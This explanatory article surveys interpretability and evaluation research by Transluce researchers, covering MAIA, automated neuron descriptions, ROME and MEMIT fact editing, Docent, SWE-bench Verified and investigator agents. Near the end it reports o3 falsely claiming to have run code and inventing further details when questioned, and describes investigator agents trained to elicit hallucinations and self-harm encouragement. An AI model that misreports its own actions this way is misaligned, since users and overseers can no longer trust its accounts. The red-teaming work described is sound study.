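| Facts | Country to capital, but "undefined" for Asia | 78% (description) |

The scoring method greatly affects the results for strings, because a roughly correct description is often enough to pick the right example. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

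GPT-4 struggled partly because it tended to start with everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. When the researchers gave it ten examples to start from, two of them relevant, its success rate on concepts rose from 56% to 89%, but it also reached 89% with the examples alone. Experiments helped more with facts, where GPT-4 scored 74% with the examples alone and 92% when it also ran experiments.

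### MAIA

The next agent had a way to get relevant examples for itself. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, which studies image models. It consists of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and a library of Python functions that it can call. A user might ask which neurons in a layer respond to forest backgrounds, or what a particular neuron detects. MAIA then writes short programs that use these tools:

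- a search for the 15 photographs in a large collection, ImageNet, that activate the neuron most;
- an image generator that works from written prompts;
- an image editor that follows instructions such as "replace the dog with a cat";
- a function that returns the neuron's activation for any image and highlights the region responsible;
- a fresh copy of GPT-4V that describes images without knowing MAIA's current hypotheses;
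- a log that keeps results for later experiments.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA first retrieved the photographs that activated the neuron most, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It drew up three hypotheses from these: the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. It then generated a picture of a face, edited it to add a bow tie, and measured the neuron's activation for both versions. The activation rose with the bow tie, which favours the necktie hypothesis because the face and chin were in both pictures. MAIA is instructed to revise its list of hypotheses after each experiment and keep testing until it is confident. For instance, it can generate bow ties on a pet and on a child to see whether the wearer matters.

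To test MAIA, the researchers had it describe 100 neurons in each of three image models. Eight human experts described a quarter of these neurons using the same tools. For every description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven pictures that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. The researchers pooled the prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the experts, and another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven that best matched each description. An image generator then produced the pictures. Pooling helps expose incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to both trains and dogs but a description mentions only trains, pictures of dogs may be classed as unrelated and still activate the neuron strongly.

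The table gives the average activation on pictures that matched each description, where higher is better:

| Image model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models and came close to the experts on two. But its lead over CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to a list of concepts without doing experiments, was small except on DINO. The experts' descriptions were also more useful to people. When online workers used descriptions of DINO neurons to pick which of four sets of images activated a neuron, they were right 67% of the time with MAIA's descriptions and 81% with the experts'. The experts' lead was smaller on the other two models.

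Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons from image-recognition software, so that they knew what each one responded to. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is also a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time.

#### Finding shortcuts and biases

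MAIA's most practical result was improving a classifier of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against a particular background, such as snow or jungle, so the network could learn to recognise the scenery instead of the dog. The test pictures had different pairings. MAIA experimented on the 50 most informative neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only those neurons raised accuracy from 73.1% to 83.7%.

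A standard statistical method for selecting 22 neurons gave 75.7%, so using fewer neurons does not explain the improvement. The same method reached 86.5% when the researchers gave it balanced pictures, in which breed and background were unrelated. MAIA had no such pictures, so it would be most useful where balanced data are hard to get.

The researchers also asked MAIA to find images that a classifier was likely to get wrong. MAIA found, for example, that the classifier tended to mislabel black labradors. The researchers describe this work as exploratory and say it found only broad types of failure.

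#### Where MAIA fails

MAIA sometimes settles on an answer too early. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the real photographs had, then stopped and gave a description specific to that picture. Its instructions may encourage this, since they have it update its hypotheses only when an image produces a higher activation than before.

MAIA's image tools are also unreliable. The generator might add a flag when MAIA asks for a flagpole without one, and the editor often fails to remove objects. A better image generator improved the descriptions for two of the three models. Replacing GPT-4V with weaker language models made the results worse. After a test on a picture of a dog, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro once reported an activation for a cat picture that did not exist. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that people still need to supervise MAIA, and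 that its failure to find a problem doesn't mean there is none.

### Do the experiments help?

Other researchers have kept building on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for a newer agent, SAIA, which can write more flexible code and reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, with up to 25 rounds of experiments per concept.

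Most of the criticism has concerned how researchers judge the explanations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes MAIA and similar methods for concentrating on the images that activate a neuron most, even though some neurons may have no well-defined function. MAIA can make its own images, but this only partly addresses the objection, because MAIA usually starts from the photographs that activate the neuron most and then looks for higher activations.

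In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues tested descriptions against neurons' behaviour on all kinds of images. For a neuron that responds only to dogs, the description "animals" fits the images that activate it most, but wrongly predicts that it will also respond to cats and horses. To catch such errors, they measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept. Checking every image would have cost about $108,000, so they chose the most informative ones, which reduced the cost to $720.

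The best method overall was Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted mix of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It did better than MAIA without designing any experiments, which is a serious challenge to the use of agents. However, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the study, notes that the study covers only a few models and mainly their later layers.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), including three of MAIA's creators, Rott Shaham, Andreas and Torralba, raised a further doubt in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain components of language models and compared its explanations with those in six published analyses by human researchers. The agent did fairly well, using about 14 tool calls per component, but Claude did about as well when it was given a fixed set of experimental results and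 had to answer in one go.

The human explanations were also sometimes unreliable as a standard. Published work had labeled one component as attending to the previous token, but it gave that token the most weight in only 42% of 150 test passages. Claude also seemed to remember the published answer to at least one of the tasks, so the agent's agreement with human researchers does not prove that it discovered anything. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers and checks whether components with the same function can replace one another. Artificial functions like those in FIND also avoid unreliable answers, though they are simpler than parts of a real model.

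### Describing every neuron in a language model

Having an agent run a long series of experiments on each of several hundred thousand neurons is expensive, so Transluce chose a cheaper method for one of its first releases. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small version of Llama. Choi is the first author and Schwettmann the last, and the others include Meng, Johnson and Steinhardt.

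They built on work that OpenAI presented in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons in the older model GPT-2 and also scored them. Transluce's version has four steps:

1. Collect examples: the researchers run a large collection of chats and web pages through Llama and keep the passages that activate the neuron most. Activations can also be negative, so they do the same for the lowest values. One neuron responds positively to mentions of the east and negatively to the Pacific Northwest.
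2. Write candidates: a language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most activating words marked, and writes a description. It does this 25 times per neuron with different selections of passages, which gives a variety of candidates.
3. Score them: a second model, the simulator, reads a candidate description and some new passages. Without seeing the neuron, it predicts the activation on each token from 0 to 10. The candidate's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.
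4. Keep the best: the highest-scoring candidate becomes the neuron's description. The researchers had also used winning descriptions from an earlier round to train the model that writes the candidates.

For each neuron, the simulator receives 20 highly activating passages and five random ones. The random passages penalise descriptions that are too broad. One neuron responds to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A candidate description that listed those fragments scored 0.86, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one about technical information or official documents scored 0.01.

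One author described 100 random neurons for comparison with the automated descriptions, spending about 3.6 minutes on each. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automated description was better for 75 of the 100 neurons.

This comparison favours the program in some ways. The human could see the simulator's scores and revise, but made only about three attempts per neuron, while the program made 25. The researchers had also trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions, so it may have learned to score them higher. With a simulator that had no such training, the program scored 0.38 and the human 0.34, a smaller but still statistically significant lead.

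The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. Transluce's interface for looking at neurons, which was used in the "berry" anecdote, relies on these descriptions.

The method is inexpensive but limited. MAIA edits images to test what causes a neuron to activate, but this method does not edit passages. Its scores also depend mostly on the passages that activate a neuron most, and Choi and colleagues found that some of the behaviour they wanted to explain involved weaker activations. For instance, some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on unrelated text.

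## The earlier work of Meng, Johnson, Choi and Chowdhury

At MIT, Kevin Meng studied where a language model stores a particular fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Knowing what a neuron responds to does not reveal where the fact is stored.

### Meng: finding and changing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts by damaging a model's input and then repairing its internals one piece at a time. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs of the same prompt:

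1. Clean run: the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Restored run: they repeat the corrupted run, but put back the saved activations for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes much more probable again, those activations carried information about the fact.

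They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points.

Each layer has an attention module, which copies information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, a small network that processes each token separately. At the end of the subject's name, the feed-forward modules had a larger effect than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and his co-authors concluded that the feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name.

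To test this, they tried to change a fact by altering a single module. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a matrix of weights W in that module as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and the output Wk, the value, encodes what the model recalls about it. The researchers compute the subject's key k\* by averaging over short random passages that end in its name. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is:

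Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

With this matrix, k\* produces exactly v\*. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and steers the change away from directions that many other subjects share. In a simplified example without C, where k\* is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, while one with the key (0.1, 0.99) receives a tenth of the change.

The researchers tested ROME on false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects they had not edited, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%. But a ROME edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's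 answers about the Space Needle does not change its answers about Seattle's landmarks.

ROME also changes only one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. For each matrix, MEMIT computes one change that fits all the new facts while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. It also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change. MEMIT then measures what is still missing, layer 4 supplies a fifth of that, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

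The table shows how often GPT-J answered correctly after 10,000 edits that added real facts:

| Method | Edited facts | Same facts, reworded | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

#### Does it matter where the fact is?

Meng and his co-authors chose which layers to edit partly from causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing results for that fact. They found almost no such relationship, and at ROME's usual layer the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in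 how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. ROME worked well at nearly every layer they tried. Their objection therefore doesn't undermine ROME as an editing method, but a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing taught researchers something about how models recall facts, including the importance of the last token of the subject's name.

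The edits themselves have held up less well under harder tests. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits in sequence, the model's answers about neighbouring facts steadily got worse, though ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested MEMIT and eight other methods with negations. A model edited to give English as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", but edited models often made this kind of mistake. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that MEMIT also overfits on newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5.

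MEMIT is still a useful baseline. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found it competitive for large numbers of edits and less damaging to the model's other abilities, but warned that one common multiple-choice test seems to favour it.

#### Docent

At Transluce, Meng worked on the text that agents produce rather than on their weights. One agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Steinhardt pointed out in *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, so people rarely read many of them in full. Meng and colleagues built Docent to speed up this work. A user loads a set of transcripts and describes a behaviour in ordinary words. People often disagree about what counts as, say, flattery, so Docent first turns the description into a detailed rubric, as Schwettmann explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. A language model then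 searches the transcripts for matching passages. The user can also edit a transcript partway through and let the agent continue from there to see whether the change affects the result.

Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to a summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, Transluce traced the drop to time limits. The newer model timed out in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. From the score alone, the newer model would have seemed worse at the tasks themselves.

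Docent's searches depend on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, its newer reporting tool cites the runs behind each claim so users can check it. The UK's AI Security Institute has also released an open-source transcript analyser, which it describes in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

### Chowdhury: faulty tests and unexpected behaviour

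Neil Chowdhury had dealt with misleading benchmark scores at OpenAI. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project, asks it to fix the code, and checks the fix with hidden tests. Some of the reports were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct fixes because they required details missing from the report.

In 2024 OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, with Chowdhury as first author. The company had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated the severity of each problem's faults from 0 to 3, and OpenAI dropped the problem if any of them gave a 2 or 3 for an unclear description or unfair tests. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and the final set has 500. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2%, about twice its best on the original benchmark, so the faulty problems had made the model look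 much less capable than it was.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding skill, but in February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited still rejected correct solutions. Three expert readers had screened each problem for unfair tests, but they did not catch them all. Chowdhury also co-wrote MLE-bench (2024), which tests agents on 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle.

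#### Investigator agents

A benchmark covers only the situations its designers thought of. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained language models to search for other situations.

One behaviour they studied is hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. Suppose the false statement is that a certain scientist won a Nobel Prize. The investigator has to write a prompt that leads the target model to make this claim. Telling the model to repeat the statement would be useless, so the prompt should be something a person might plausibly write. In symbols, with x for the prompt and y for the false statement, the investigator should favour prompts in proportion to:

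p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The first factor is how probable the prompt makes the false statement, and the second is how natural the prompt is. Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers trained the investigator in stages. It first learned from ordinary conversations by reading the answer and writing the prompt. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which is training on a score, to favour prompts that made the target statement more probable. Such training tends to settle on one kind of prompt, so a third stage, which *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes as iterative, trained the investigator to find different kinds.

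The researchers reported a hallucination rate of 85%, which measures how well the investigator finds errors. Ordinary users would see these errors far less often.

#### The o3 report

For its April 2025 report on o3, Transluce used an investigator agent to hold many conversations with a pre-release version of the model, and used Docent to search them. o3 had no tools in the test, but it often claimed to have run code. When a user asked for a large random prime number, for example, o3 gave a number that was not prime and described a program it claimed to have used to check it. When asked to explain the error, o3 invented further details, such as a mistake in copying the number. In other conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

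The researchers suggested several explanations but did not establish which was right. Training that rewards correct final answers may lead a model to answer confidently even when it lacks the information. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools while reasoning, so it may describe using them even when it has none. o3 also had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so it lacked the information needed to explain how it had reached an earlier answer. OpenAI has since retired o3, and the findings may not apply to its successors.

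### Johnson: measuring what a model does not know

Made-up answers would be less of a problem if models could reliably report what they haven't learned, but a low probability isn't enough to identify these gaps. When asked for a certain digit of π, a model may give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because a correct reply can be phrased in many other ways. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found a way to separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

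They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, giving it the first answer when it predicts the second. If the model already has the right probability for each answer, the first answer doesn't help it predict the second. So if the first answer changes its prediction, the model lacked some information about how likely the answers were.

Take two coins. The model knows that the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance, and the model cannot tell which. It is right to predict heads with probability 0.5 for both. But after one toss lands heads, the probability that the next toss is heads is still 0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the other. Johnson and colleagues turn this difference into a number:

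V = p(heads) · [p(heads again | heads) − p(heads)]

For the fair coin, V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the second coin, V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. V is the covariance between the two tosses, and it equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. The second coin's true probability of heads is either 0 or 1, so the model's 0.5 is off by 0.5, and 0.5² = 0.25.

The usual alternative is to train several models and see whether they disagree. That can fail, because models that all miss the same pattern will agree on a wrong answer. The method Johnson and his co-authors developed requires no assumption about what the pattern looks like. In their experiments on ambiguous pictures, artificial text and navigation in a simple grid world, it estimated the gaps more accurately than existing techniques.

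The proof requires the model to be calibrated on pairs, meaning that pairs it gives a 30% probability come up 30% of the time. It also requires two independent answers to each question, which most text on the internet does not provide. The method compares the model with the people who supplied the answers, so if they all believe the same myth, a model that has learned it will have a V of zero.

#### A bound on rare behaviour

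Transluce's June 2025 report on pathological behaviours estimates a different quantity, which is how often a model does something harmful but rare. If such behaviour occurs five times in a million conversations, a tester would need about 200,000 random conversations to expect a single case. An investigator agent can find cases much faster, but it searches only for them, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often they occur in ordinary use.

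The report corrects for this with what it calls a propensity bound, or PRBO. Let p(x) be the probability of a prompt in ordinary use, as estimated by a language model, q(x) the probability that the investigator writes it, and b(x) the probability that the target model then misbehaves. The general form of such a bound on the overall rate P is:

log P ≥ average of [log b(x) + log p(x) − log q(x)]

The average is over prompts that the investigator writes. Suppose it chooses equally among 100 prompts, so q is 0.01 for each, and that each prompt has a probability of one in ten million in ordinary use and makes the model misbehave half the time. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.0000001 / 0.01, or five in a million. If the investigator could write only one of those prompts, q would be 1 and the bound would be a hundred times lower. The investigator therefore earns a higher reward for finding many natural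 prompts than for finding one strange one.

Transluce trained investigators to raise this bound, and they found models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts, according to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's page. The bound can show that a behaviour is more common than some figure, but a low bound does not show that a model is safe, because the investigator may have missed prompts that trigger the behaviour. The bound also depends on how well p(x) matches what real users write.

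### Choi: what models work out without being told

Prompts and answers also show only part of what a model has inferred. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Dami Choi, Johannes Treutlein and five co-authors fine-tuned GPT models on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code. When asked about the coded city, the model could identify it as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

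No single training example identifies the city, because one distance only places it somewhere on a circle, and it takes several distances to fix a point. The model identified the city without writing out any reasoning, so it had combined the examples during training. In similar experiments, models trained only on individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on complex problems. Still, it suggests that deleting every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may not remove the fact from the model. In 2023, Choi also co-wrote a paper on a method for developers to prove to outsiders which data they used to train a model.

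#### What models infer about their users

Models make similar inferences during conversations. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks about exchange rates, a model may assume that the user is French and answer in euros. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, tried to read such assumptions from a model's activations. This matters because a model might give worse answers if it infers that the user is a beginner, or simply agree if it infers that the user holds a certain opinion.

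The researchers first had to find out what the model assumes about the user, which may differ from the truth. To do this, they used what they call revealed beliefs. They asked the model questions whose answers depend on the user, such as where to renew a driving licence, and had another language model judge what the replies assumed. For example, an answer that names an office in Tokyo implies that the user lives in Japan.

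They then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that receives the original's activations and answers questions about them. The training data came from up to 109,000 artificial examples. In each one, the model's instructions stated a fact about the user, and the user then asked a question. The decoder received only the activations from the user's question, so it could not read the fact directly from the instructions.

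The researchers tested decoders for two versions of Llama 3.1 on real conversations from the PRISM dataset. For the smaller version, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which suggests that it was reading the model's assumption and not just clues about the user. For the larger version, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with at most 26% for direct questioning. The larger model may be more reluctant to guess a person's gender. If so, asking models what they assume could become less useful as models improve.

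A decoder might also read information that the model never uses. To check, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations until the decoder's output indicated a different kind of user, for instance a man instead of a woman, and looked at whether the model's answers changed too. The answers changed when the decoder was connected to all the model's layers, but mostly stayed the same when it read only a middle layer. The two decoders had been about equally accurate, so accurate reading is weak evidence that a model's assumption about the user affects its behaviour.

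The evidence on real conversations is also narrow, because the researchers could establish revealed beliefs only for gender and only in the smaller model. The questions they tried for other attributes biased the answers. A month later, Huang and colleagues applied the idea of a trained decoder more generally. Their system compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, then answers questions about the model's behaviour from that list.
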